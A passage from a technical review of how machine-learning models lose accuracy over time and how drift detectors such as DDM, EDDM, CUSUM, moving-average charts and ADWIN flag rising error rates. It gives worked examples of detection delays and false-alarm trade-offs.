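*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that the F1 score of a fraud-detection model that nobody updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive time windows. A model trained on the third window scored 0.30 on the first window and 0.22 on the last, a loss of about the same proportion. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from later fraud being harder to detect with these methods rather than from the model's age, and retraining recovered only a little of the loss.

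### Frozen language models

Many newer classifiers are large language models that developers use without further training. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) tested models that answer questions about a text with a probability instead of generated words. Here, the text described what analysis tools had found in a Windows program. For most of their detectors, they trained a small classifier on the language model's answers or internal representation, using malware from before November 2019. The detector they propose had an AUC of 0.995 on malware from January to September 2020. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the detector's AUC can have fallen by at most about 0.005.

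However, the test is weak evidence of how language models age, because the language models appeared in 2026, years after the malware in the test, and only the small classifiers were old. The detector also flagged 1.45% of harmless programs, although the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1%. They had divided the harmless files by program, not by date, so the excess is not evidence of aging.

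Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. The models did worse on more recent articles in a task about which papers a scientific article cites, but better on more recent stories in a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020. These results show that a fixed model's score depends on the date of the test data and can rise or fall as the data gets more recent. Neither trend shows accuracy changing after deployment, since the news stories are all older than the model.

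To separate a model's age from the difficulty of the data, Thomas and colleagues trained a small language model on each year of web text and tested it on every other year. They subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year from each result. The remaining loss grew smoothly with the distance between the two years, and it was larger when the test text came after the training year than when it came before. Language models therefore get worse with age, at least when they are small and trained on a single year of text.

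### Simulated deployments of regression models

The most widely quoted figure on model aging comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found degradation in 91% of the cases tested. The tests covered 32 datasets and four types of model: ridge regression (a linear model), random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. These were regression models, which predict a number such as tomorrow's temperature, so each prediction is judged by how far off it is rather than as simply right or wrong.

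In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, Vela and colleagues picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it and tested the model on data from dT days later. They measured the change with the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome. A value of 1 means that the model is as good as when it was new. If its predictions of flight delays were typically off by 10 minutes at first, a value of 2 means that they are now off by about 14, because the errors are squared.

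The relative error changed with dT in several ways. In *gradual* degradation, it grew no faster than linearly. In *explosive* degradation, it stayed near 1 for a long time and then rose sharply. In other cases, the median error grew only moderately while the gap between good and bad deployments widened, so the median became a poorer guide to any particular model's error. Some errors also rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even in datasets with no visible seasons.

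On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for about a year and then broke down, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. The comparison shows that the same drift can make one model fail while another stays accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that aging is a separate phenomenon from drift, but the expected error of a fixed model can't change unless the data do. They had checked only that the outcomes contained no abrupt changes, so the relation between inputs and outcomes could still have changed.

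The 91% figure is how often degradation occurred across 128 pairs of one dataset and one type of model. It does not measure how much accuracy the models lost or how many deployed models fail, and none of the models was in live use. The pairs are also far from a random sample of applications, since 15 of the 32 datasets record flight delays at American airports and 11 record share prices.

### Speed, suddenness and the choice of model

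Measured losses range from almost nothing to all of a model's predictive ability within a year. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports one of the fastest declines, in a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Without retraining, the classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than random scoring. With quarterly retraining, it stayed much steadier. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports that the AUC of a fraud model built with the boosting program XGBoost fell by only 0.0017, to 0.900, on later transactions.

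An average loss per year can hide a sudden drop. The sepsis RNN's AUC fell by 0.204 over roughly a decade, or about 0.02 a year, but it fell by only 0.006 between the first two periods and by 0.145 between the next two. The change was even more sudden than these figures suggest, because the 2014–2016 group includes patients from both before and after the code switch. Long test periods make an abrupt drop look gradual. The clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed month by month did decline gradually.

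Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open language models on 12 dated datasets and found that the previous year's score predicted each year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. Using the latest score helps with slow changes, but it would not have helped anyone anticipate the new diagnosis codes.

The loss also depends on the type of model, though no type is reliably the most stable. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, lost 0.063 on the same transactions where XGBoost barely changed. The sepsis RNN lost far more than logistic regression when both used Epic's inputs, but less when both used Dascena's.

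Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared many architectures on the yearbook portraits. They trained each one on all photographs up to a given date and averaged its accuracy over the later years. The best convolutional networks, which pick out small local details of an image, were about 93% accurate on their own period and lost about 14 points on later ones. Models that other developers had already trained on large general image collections, and in which the researchers trained only a final layer, lost 8 to 10 points. The most stable model, a small, simple network, lost 7 points but started at 69%. The convolutional networks were still far more accurate on average in later years, so a bank that chose a model for its stability alone could end up with a less accurate one.

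Frozen models did not have an advantage on every task. When Holzinger and Colletti tested models on sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most lost about 3 points of AUC, whether frozen or not. DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language model, lost 6.5 points, although it had been the most stable model at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews.

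## Detectors that track the running error rate

Researchers measured the losses described above from years of past records, but anyone running a model needs to notice a loss while outcomes are still coming in. A *drift detector* is a rule applied to a stream of numbers, often the error stream, that determines after each number whether to raise an alarm. The *detection delay* is the number of cases between a change and the alarm it causes. A *false alarm* is one raised when the kind of change the detector is meant to find has not happened. Most settings that shorten the delay also produce more false alarms.

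### Windows that shrink when accuracy falls

Early systems tracked accuracy to decide how much old data to keep. FLORA2, which Widmer and Kubat presented in their work on hidden contexts, learned rules from a window of recent examples and measured its accuracy over a fixed number of recent predictions. If accuracy was below 70% and falling, FLORA2 treated this as drift and dropped the oldest 20% of the window. It did the same if its rules had become too complicated for the number of examples they covered. Otherwise, it kept the window the same size if the rules appeared stable and enlarged it if they did not.

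On STAGGER's three concepts, which changed every 40 examples, FLORA2's accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%. Widmer and Kubat also tried changes spread over 50, 100 or 200 examples, and found that the more sudden ones were easier to detect. The 70% limit was a weakness, because a model that is normally 95% accurate could lose 20 points without crossing it. Widmer and Kubat thought it hopeless to make the rule completely general and free of such settings.

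*Adaptive Information Filtering* (Klinkenberg and Renz, 1998) detects change by comparing a system's performance with its own past performance. The system picked relevant texts out of business news that arrived in batches of 130. For each batch, it calculated its accuracy, its recall (the share of relevant texts that it found) and its precision (the share of selected texts that were relevant). Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, because most texts are irrelevant and a filter that rejects everything can still be right most of the time. The system flagged a possible change if any of the three measures fell more than five standard errors below its average over the last ten batches. If the measure was also less than half its value in the previous batch, the system treated the change as sudden and kept only the newest batch for training. Otherwise, it halved its window of training data.

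In one test, the reader's interest switched from antitrust cases to joint ventures halfway through. Training on only the latest batch, instead of on all earlier texts, raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 percentage points across eight learning methods. The adjustable window added another 1.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from discarding old data rather than from detecting when to discard it.

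### The Drift Detection Method

In 2004, Gama and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM), a test that needs only the error stream and works with any classifier. Cerqueira and colleagues class it as a control chart, a rule that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves the range expected by chance.

After case i, DDM calculates the error rate over all predictions so far, p_i, and its standard deviation:

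s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

The standard deviation describes how far chance typically moves an error rate measured on i independent cases. While the distribution stays the same, p_i should settle or fall as the model learns, and s_i shrinks. DDM stores the values of p_i and s_i from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then compares each new sum with two levels:

- Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min
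- Drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

DDM starts storing incoming cases when the sum reaches the warning level. If the sum drops back below that level, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the model. If the sum reaches the drift level, DDM trains a new model on the stored cases and discards the older cases.

Suppose a model has been wrong on 10% of 1,000 cases. Then p_min is 0.100 and s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.0095, which puts the warning level at 0.119 and the drift level at 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 20% and errors arrive at exactly that rate, p_i + s_i reaches the warning level after about 106 more cases and the drift level after about 239. At that point the running error rate is still only 11.9%, because it also includes the first 1,000 cases. The new model gets about 130 training cases, all from after the change.

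If the same jump comes after 10,000 stable cases, the alarm takes about 640 cases instead of 239. A longer history has two opposite effects. It shrinks s_min to 0.003, so a smaller rise in the running error rate is enough for an alarm. But it also dilutes each new error among more old cases, and this effect is stronger. In terms of counts, DDM needs about 24 errors more than expected after 1,000 stable cases and about 64 after 10,000. For a long history of n cases, the delay is roughly

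2 √(n p (1 − p)) / Δe

where p is the old error rate and Δe the error jump. The delay therefore grows with the square root of the calm period. After 100,000 stable cases it would be about 1,900.

A short history causes a different problem. If the error rate rises from 10% to 12% after 1,000 cases, the running error rate climbs towards 12%, but the drift level is 12.8%, so DDM raises the alarm only by chance. If the same rise comes after 10,000 cases, the drift level is 10.9%, and DDM detects the rise after about 4,800 more cases.

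A later variant, the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM), handles long periods without drift by discarding old cases and recalculating its statistics from recent ones. According to Khan and Sadaoui's *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), RDDM detects more drifts than DDM, and earlier, but its settings need careful tuning.

### The 2004 experiments

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples of each concept. In one of them, SINE1, points below a sine curve are positive at first, and then the labels swap. A decision tree trained without drift detection ended with an error rate of 0.490, compared with 0.081 for one with DDM. The tree without detection did about as well as guessing because it had learned from examples in which the same points had opposite labels.

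A perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier, gained much less from detection. On SINE1 its error rate was already 0.126 without detection, probably because it adjusts to each new example and so overwrites the old concept. On the GAUSS dataset its error rate was 0.384 without detection and 0.386 with it. The positives in GAUSS form a compact cluster among widely scattered negatives, and a straight line separates the two poorly no matter how recent the training data is. On the same data, detection reduced the error rate of a neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, from 0.395 to 0.150.

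The test conditions favored DDM. Several of the changes were complete reversals, most of the datasets had no noise, and DDM was compared with models that never deliberately discarded data. Klinkenberg and Renz had already found that even a crude fixed window does much better than keeping all the data.

The test on real data used the Australian electricity-market records that Prati and de Faria later analyzed. The task was to predict whether the price in each half-hour would be above or below its recent average. For the final week, a decision tree trained on all earlier data had an error rate of 23.5%, and one trained on only the last year had 24.7%. DDM selected the most recent 3,548 records, and a tree trained on those had an error rate of 19.9%. Gama and colleagues also tried 133 different starting points for the training data and used the test answers to pick the best one, which gave 19.0%.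 DDM's selection was therefore close to the best one found in hindsight.

For the final day, the error rates were 18.7% with all the data, 12.5% with the last year and 10.4% with DDM, which equaled the best choice in hindsight. These differences are weak evidence because a day has only 48 half-hours, so the rates correspond to nine, six and five errors. The experiment shows that DDM chose useful training data, but not that its alarms matched real changes, because nobody knows when the electricity market drifted.

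To check for false alarms, Gama and colleagues ran DDM with a decision tree on Adult, a set of census records from a single point in time. DDM never raised an alarm, and they took this as evidence that the method is robust. But in *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) later ran several detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, using a logistic model that kept learning. At its default settings, DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing changed.

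Gama and colleagues describe DDM's drift level as 99% confidence, but that figure would apply to a single check. DDM checks after every case, which gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. It also compares the current error rate with the lowest so far, which is partly due to chance. A model that happens to make few errors early on can trigger an alarm just by returning to its normal error rate.

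### Distances between errors

The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), from 2006, measures how many cases pass between one error and the next. When a model gets worse, its errors come closer together. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, EDDM calculates the mean distance between errors, p′, and the standard deviation of the distances, s′. It stores the highest value that p′ + 2s′ has reached and compares the current value with it:

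(p′ + 2s′) / (p′_max + 2s′_max)

EDDM gives a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and declares drift when it falls below 0.90.

If errors are independent and the error rate is 10%, the mean distance between errors is 10 cases and the standard deviation is about 9.5, so p′ + 2s′ is about 29. At an error rate of 20%, it would be about 14. EDDM raises the alarm when the value drops to about 26, which corresponds to a steady error rate of only 11.1%. It can therefore detect the rise from 10% to 12% that DDM misses after a short history.

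The same sensitivity makes EDDM prone to false alarms. After 100 errors, chance alone typically moves the mean distance by almost a tenth of its value, and a drop of a tenth in p′ + 2s′ is enough to trigger an alarm. In Oda's tests, EDDM had a false-alarm rate of 100%. Khan and Sadaoui also call it sensitive to noise and recommend it over DDM for moderately gradual changes but not for sudden ones.

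Long stable periods delay detection by EDDM even more than by DDM. DDM's margin narrows as cases accumulate, but EDDM always requires the same proportional drop, so ten times as much history makes its delay ten times as long.

### Cumulative sums

DDM and EDDM both average over everything since the last alarm. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test adds up evidence of extra errors and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. The method is much older than research on concept drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) traces the closely related Page-Hinkley test to a 1954 paper by Page.

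Let e_t be entry t of the error stream (1 for an error), and let p_0 be the normal error rate. A version that Minato and colleagues analyze keeps the score

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p_0 − δ)

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold λ. The tolerance δ is the size of a rise that is too small to matter.

With p_0 = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, each wrong prediction adds 0.89 to the score and each right one subtracts 0.11, though the score can't go below zero. At the normal error rate, the score loses 0.01 per case on average, so it keeps returning to zero. If the error rate rises to 20%, the score gains 0.09 per case. In general, the expected delay is about

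λ / (Δe − δ)

Minato and colleagues tried thresholds of 8, 25 and 50. For this jump, these thresholds give delays of about 89, 278 and 556 cases. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay, but the expected time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, so waiting somewhat longer can prevent many false alarms.

The length of the calm period doesn't affect this delay, because the score was near zero just before the change however long the model had been running. The table compares CUSUM with the other two methods, assuming an initial error rate of 10% and errors that arrive exactly at the expected rate.

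| Detector | Rise to 20% after 1,000 cases | Rise to 20% after 10,000 | Rise to 12% after 1,000 | Rise to 12% after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 239 | 640 | no alarm | 4,800 |
| EDDM | 190 | 1,900 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| CUSUM, λ = 25, δ = 0.01 | 280 | 280 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The delays show that DDM and EDDM detect drift more slowly the longer a model has worked well, which is a problem for a bank whose model has been stable for years. The delays can't be used to rank the three rules, because the rules produce false alarms at different rates.

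For independent observations, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay of any rule with the same average time between false alarms, provided that the error rates before and after the change are known. In practice, the rate before the change is an estimate and the rate after it is unknown. Common versions of the Page-Hinkley test replace the fixed p_0 with the running average of the error stream. This removes one setting, but when the error rate rises, the average starts to rise too, so each further error adds slightly less to the score. Cumulative methods can also miss a drift if the model updates itself and recovers before the score reaches λ.

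### A moving-average chart

Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) objected in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* that users of most existing detectors could not know how often to expect a false alarm. If a detector raises five alarms in 500 cases, they may reflect five real changes or just the usual number of false alarms for that detector on stable data.

Their method compares two estimates of the error rate. One is the ordinary running error rate p_t, which changes slowly. The other is a moving average that favors recent cases:

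Z_t = (1 − w) Z_{t−1} + w e_t

With the recommended weight w = 0.2, the latest case counts for 20% of the average, the one before for 16%, and so on. The chart signals drift when the recent average is too far above the long-run one:

Z_t > p_t + L σ_t

Here σ_t is the standard deviation of Z_t, which after the first few cases is close to √(p_t (1 − p_t) · w / (2 − w)). The limit L determines how often false alarms occur. The value needed for a given frequency depends on the error rate, so Ross and colleagues simulated many error rates and fitted formulas for L to the results. The chart updates L after every case to keep the expected frequency of false alarms constant.

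At an error rate of 10%, σ_t is 0.10. For one false alarm per 400 cases, the formula gives an L of about 3.4, so the chart signals drift when Z_t exceeds 0.44. Starting from 0.10, three wrong predictions in a row take Z_t to 0.28, then 0.42, then 0.54, which is enough. Three given predictions are all wrong once in 1,000 times at an error rate of 10%, and eight times as often at 20%. (The formula printed for one false alarm per 1,000 cases gives an L of only 1.9 at this error rate. Rarer false alarms require a higher limit, not a lower one, so the printed coefficients are probably wrong.)

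Ross and colleagues tested the chart on short streams in which the labels swapped halfway. On a SINE stream of 400 cases, a linear classifier was right 52% of the time without detection and 90% with it. They also compared settings that gave a false alarm every 100 cases with settings that gave one every 600. The less sensitive settings did slightly better when the change came after 200 cases, and the more sensitive ones generally did better when it came after 50. This is because every false alarm makes the system discard a good model, and a longer stable period leaves more time for false alarms.

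On the electricity records, the chart raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Two other detectors also reached 86% with their best settings. The chart did best when set to give a false alarm every 100 cases, which Ross and colleagues took as a sign that the market changes often. Another possible explanation is that prices in neighboring half-hours tend to be alike, so a model that restarts often may do well by following the latest prices, even without drift.

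### Assumptions behind the alarm

All these methods need outcomes to arrive promptly. Researchers who study them usually assume that each outcome is known before the next prediction. In the example, DDM needs 239 cases with known outcomes. If the bank makes 1,000 one-year loans a month, it will have made about 12,000 more by the time the first loans after a change come due. Cerqueira and colleagues call performance monitoring impractical when outcomes take that long to arrive, and Bayram and colleagues name the need for quick feedback as the main challenge for this family of detectors.

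The formulas for s_i and σ_t also assume that errors are independent. Loan defaults often aren't, because one factory closure can cause several at once. If errors always came in pairs, the variance of the error rate would be twice what DDM calculates. Its margin of three standard deviations would then equal only about 2.1 actual standard deviations, and false alarms would be much more common.

The last assumption is a stable baseline. Suppose someone sets p_0 to 0.10 for a model whose true error rate has always been 0.12. With δ = 0.01, the CUSUM score gains 0.01 per case on average and reaches a threshold of 25 after about 2,500 cases, although nothing has changed. A constant baseline may also cause an alarm every winter if the bank's model does worse every December. The distribution has changed, so the alarm is correct in that sense, but a model retrained on December's loans may no longer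 fit by February.

### Comparisons from 2026

Khan and Sadaoui compared 15 methods on six artificial streams, each with three drifts, and on two real datasets. They included EDDM, RDDM and the moving-average chart, but not DDM, CUSUM or Page-Hinkley. After each alarm, the system retrained one of two simple classifiers on recent cases. They judged each method by the classifier's AUC, so the comparison measures how useful the alarms were, not how prompt or accurate they were.

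With the better classifier, an incremental decision tree, the average AUC on streams with sudden drift was 0.62 for EDDM, 0.63 for the moving-average chart and 0.58 for RDDM. FTDD, which uses Fisher's exact test to compare recent errors with earlier ones, reached 0.69. On gradual drift, all four were between 0.58 and 0.60. Most of these results are not much better than random scoring. An adaptive random forest averaged 0.94 on both kinds of drift, so the streams were not too hard to learn.

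The study can't show what went wrong. The detectors may have missed the drifts, or they may have detected them but left the classifier with too few cases to learn from, since the window held only 50. Khan and Sadaoui report neither detection delays nor false alarms, and they include no classifier without a detector for comparison.

The detectors ranked differently on the real data. When the system used the simpler classifier on records of network attacks, FTDD had an AUC of 0.38, while EDDM, RDDM, the moving-average chart and six other detectors all had 0.80. The same nine tied at 0.75 on the electricity records. These ties suggest that the choice among the nine hardly mattered there, perhaps because few of them raised alarms that changed the model much.

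Two other evaluations from 2026 measured the alarms themselves and reached different conclusions about DDM. Oda found a false-alarm rate of 65% for DDM across all streams and 13% for Page-Hinkley, with both missing 5% of drifts. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) groups DDM with Page-Hinkley as a conservative method that limits false alarms but responds slowly, and ranks CUSUM among the fastest. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Oda's figure for stable data is the share of runs with an alarm, while the benchmark ranks detectors by precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that raises one false alarm in every long run does badly on the first measure but can do well on the second. The streams, classifiers and settings may also have mattered, so neither ranking reliably predicts how DDM will behave on a new stream.

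Oda also tried to tune each detector to raise no false alarms on stable streams. No setting Oda tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley raised no false alarms, but only with a threshold so high that it missed every drift on the SEA streams.

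## Detectors that compare time windows, and the control of false alarms

DDM takes longer to detect drift as a model's history grows because it averages new errors with all the old ones. A detector can avoid this by comparing the error rate over recent cases with the rate over older ones. Its designer has to decide where "recent" begins and how large a difference justifies an alarm.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a method that finds the boundary from the data, so users don't have to guess how fast the world will change. The method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent entries from the error stream and takes three steps after each new case:

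1. It adds the new entry to the window, which now holds n entries.
2. It tries every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ entries and a newer part with n₁.
3. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε_cut at any split, it reports a change and drops the oldest entries until no split exceeds the bound.

The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. The bound is

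ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The user sets δ, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each step. The n inside the logarithm adjusts for the number of splits. m measures how much evidence a split provides. It is always less than the size of the smaller part, so a long history can't make up for a lack of recent cases.

Suppose the window holds 1,000 cases, δ is 0.05 and ADWIN is comparing two halves of 500. Then m is 250, ln(80,000) is about 11.3, and ε_cut is √(11.3/500), or 0.15. If the model was wrong on 10% of the first half, this split triggers an alarm only if the model is wrong on more than 25% of the second.

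A conventional test at the 5% level, run once at a split chosen in advance, needs a rise of only about 3 points. ADWIN needs more partly because it tries so many splits, and partly because its bound allows for the largest possible variance, which belongs to an error rate of 50%. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore give a second bound for practical use, based on the variance σ² of the entries in the window:

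ε_cut = √( (2/m) σ² ln(2n/δ) ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2n/δ)

In the same example, this lowers the required rise to about 14 points, or to 10 points for a model that starts at an error rate of 2%. A stricter δ increases the required rise only slightly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. At δ = 0.002, a common software default, the first bound increases from 15 to 17 points.

The bound also shows how the delay depends on the error jump Δe. After a very long stable period, m is close to n₁, the number of cases since the change. ADWIN raises the alarm once Δe exceeds ε_cut, which happens when

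n₁ ≈ ln(4n/δ) / (2Δe²)

A jump half as large takes about four times as many cases to detect, because the chance variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. CUSUM's delay also grows as 1/Δe² when its settings are matched to the size of the jump. With fixed settings, the delay grows only as 1/Δe, but to catch smaller jumps the user has to lower the tolerance and then raise the threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

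A longer stable history shortens ADWIN's detection delay but lengthens DDM's. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 20% and errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, the second bound gives a delay of about 680 cases after 1,000 stable ones and about 410 after 10,000. DDM's delays for the same jump were 239 and 640 cases.

ADWIN responds to differences in either direction, so a model that suddenly improves also triggers it. Its guarantee applies to each step separately, so a 5% chance of a false alarm at every step would allow one every 20 cases on average. In practice, false alarms are much rarer because the bound is conservative. Trying every split is slow, so Bifet and Gavaldà developed a faster version, ADWIN2, which groups older entries into larger and larger blocks and tries only the splits between blocks.

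### Other ways to compare old and new

Several other detectors compare older results with recent ones. They differ in what they compare and in how they decide that a difference is too large to be due to chance.

| Detector | Older data | Recent data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPD | All earlier cases since the last alarm | Latest 30 cases | Two error rates, with a test of equal proportions |
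| HDDM | An earlier moving average | The current moving average | Two averages, with Hoeffding's inequality |
| FHDDM | The best window so far | The current window | Two accuracies, with Hoeffding's inequality |
| MDDM | The best weighted window so far | The current window, with more weight on newer cases | Two weighted accuracies, with McDiarmid's inequality |
| KSWIN | A random sample of older values | Latest 30 values | Two whole distributions, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |

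STEPD, from 2007, uses the standard test for equal proportions to compare the error rate in the latest 30 cases with the rate in earlier ones. After 1,000 cases with an error rate of 10%, three errors would be expected in the latest 30, and STEPD declares drift at its usual significance level of 0.003 if there are at least nine. If the true error rate has doubled to 20%, the chance of nine or more errors in a given set of 30 cases is only 13%. STEPD can therefore detect a large jump within a few dozen cases, but it detects a moderate one only when the latest 30 cases happen to contain unusually many errors.

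Under Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). Unlike STEPD's test, this bound doesn't rely on a normal approximation. Pesaranghader (2018) uses it in FHDDM, which slides a window over the predictions and compares its accuracy with the highest accuracy of any window so far. With a window of 100 predictions and the bound set to one in a million, accuracy has to fall 26 percentage points below that highest value before FHDDM signals drift. Like DDM's lowest error rate, the highest accuracy so far is partly luck, which is one reason to set the bound so low.

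McDiarmid's inequality extends the same reasoning to weighted averages. MDDM uses it to give newer cases more weight, so that errors after a change shift the average sooner. But a weighted window contains less information than an unweighted one of the same length, so the difference must be larger to be significant.

KSWIN compares two distributions by finding the largest gap between their cumulative curves. For a stream of zeros and ones, this adds nothing to comparing averages, because the distribution depends only on the share of ones. It can help with regression models, where the distribution of errors can change while their average stays the same. For example, if a model's predictions of flight delays used to be off by 10 minutes every time and are now either exact or off by 20, with equal probability, the average absolute error is unchanged, but KSWIN can detect the difference.

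The choice of test may matter less than its threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which different tests led to similar accuracy once researchers had calibrated each test's sensitivity.

Detectors can behave very differently at the settings people use in practice. In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers once, then checked each new batch of data for drift without retraining them. On three artificial datasets with sudden drift, ADWIN flagged the right batch every time and raised no false alarms with any of the five classifiers. DDM and EDDM detected none of these drifts, and the version of HDDM with unweighted averages missed most of them. When one class was twice as common as the other, ADWIN still raised no false alarms but detected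 the drift only near the end of the stream.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested detectors on electricity records that contain a change with a known date. On 2 May 1997, new rules allowed wholesale trade between Australian states, and three inputs that had been constant began to vary. ADWIN flagged that week and neither of the earlier weeks, and DDM did the same with three of the classifiers. EDDM and both versions of HDDM flagged every week. On airline data, where flights from Friday to Sunday differ from those earlier in the week, even the best combination of detector and classifier raised a false alarm on one of the two drift-free days.

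These false-alarm rates are very rough because they come from so few drift-free batches. The researchers had also chosen the best settings for each detector. They found that error-based detectors could flag every drift-free batch when the artificial drift was very slow. Some of those alarms may have been early detections, because the data-generating software centers a gradual drift on its nominal date, so some cases that follow the new pattern appear before then.

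### Window length

Small differences are hard to detect because an error rate measured on a limited number of cases is uncertain. To distinguish an old rate p₁ from a new rate p₂, each window needs about

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,000 labelled cases in each window.

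| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labelled cases needed per window |
|---|---|
| 11% | 11,600 |
| 12% | 3,000 |
| 15% | 540 |
| 20% | 155 |

If the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, it needs three months of loans after the change to detect a two-point rise, and it still has to wait for them to come due. A very long record of the old error rate would roughly halve the new window, to about 1,500 loans, but could not reduce it further.

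Longer windows have more power but react more slowly to large jumps. With 500 cases in each window, the test has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the rise to 12%. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the test reaches its limit after about 160 new cases. With 3,000 cases in each window, it takes about 380, because the new errors at first make up only a small part of the recent window. No single length is best for both changes, which is why ADWIN tries many.

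Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that trying many window lengths does not solve the underlying problem. A detector compares two samples, and the drift it detects depends on where the stream is split. Their example is a stream whose average climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps. If the older part is short, it represents the starting distribution well, but the newer part mixes almost everything that came later. The averages of the two parts differ by about 5 wherever the split falls, which is half of the total change. If an error rate rises steadily from 10% to 20% within ADWIN's window, no split is expected to show a difference of more than about 5 percentage points.

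Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that drift detection is ill-posed, because in practice nobody can verify most alarms, and retraining on recent data can improve accuracy even after a false alarm. To test whether detection helps, they compared it with simpler strategies on eleven real or partly real data streams. One strategy restarted a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, from scratch at regular intervals, usually every 60 cases. It was more accurate than the same classifier with ADWIN on eight streams and with DDM on nine. The exceptions included two streams of insect recordings, where ADWIN beat regular resets by 9 and 13 percentage points. When an incremental decision tree replaced naive Bayes, regular resets beat ADWIN on only five streams.

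On the electricity records, naive Bayes was right 76% of the time without a detector, 82% with ADWIN or DDM, and 86% with regular resets. A rule that repeated the previous outcome was right 85% of the time. This supports the suspicion that frequent restarts do well on these records by following the latest prices.

The type of model had a larger effect than the detector. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared an adaptive random forest, which uses drift detectors to replace its trees, with an ordinary random forest retrained regularly on all the data so far. When both updated on the same schedule, the ordinary forest was more accurate on eight of the eleven streams. This is good evidence against using a detector only to schedule retraining when retraining takes few resources. The evidence against using one to warn people about a failing model is weaker, because none of the experiments measured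 whether alarms led people to stop relying on bad predictions.

### Repeated tests and average run length

Suppose the bank runs a test at the 5% level every day on a model whose error rate never changes. It should expect 365 × 0.05, or about 18, false alarms in a year. If each test uses separate data, the chance of a year with no false alarms is less than one in 100 million. Overlapping data would make the alarms cluster but would not change the expected number.

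The bank could divide the 5% among the 365 tests, which would limit the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. Each test would have a level of 0.014%, and z_α would rise from 1.645 to 3.64. Detecting an increase from 10% to 12% with 80% power on a given day would take about 9,800 cases in each window instead of 3,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, criticize such corrections as too conservative because they don't account for tests sharing most of their data. The correction also assumes a fixed number of tests, while a monitoring system may run indefinitely.

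Repeatedly testing a growing dataset at the 5% level without a correction will almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually. Similarly, DDM's 99% confidence level applies only to a single check.

A more natural measure for continuous monitoring is the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm when nothing changes. For the daily 5% test, it is 20 days. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, suggest one false alarm per 1,000 steps as a rough guideline. Some false alarms will still come much sooner. If the average run length is 1,000 steps and the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step, there is a 39% chance that the first one comes within 500 steps.

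A bank could instead require a low chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. Shekhar and Ramdas point out that this stricter guarantee slows detection, because detecting drift quickly means tolerating an occasional false alarm. The better choice depends on the consequences of a false alarm. One a year may be fine if an analyst only has to look at some charts, but a bank might want the stricter guarantee if an alarm stops all lending.

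### Tests valid at every moment

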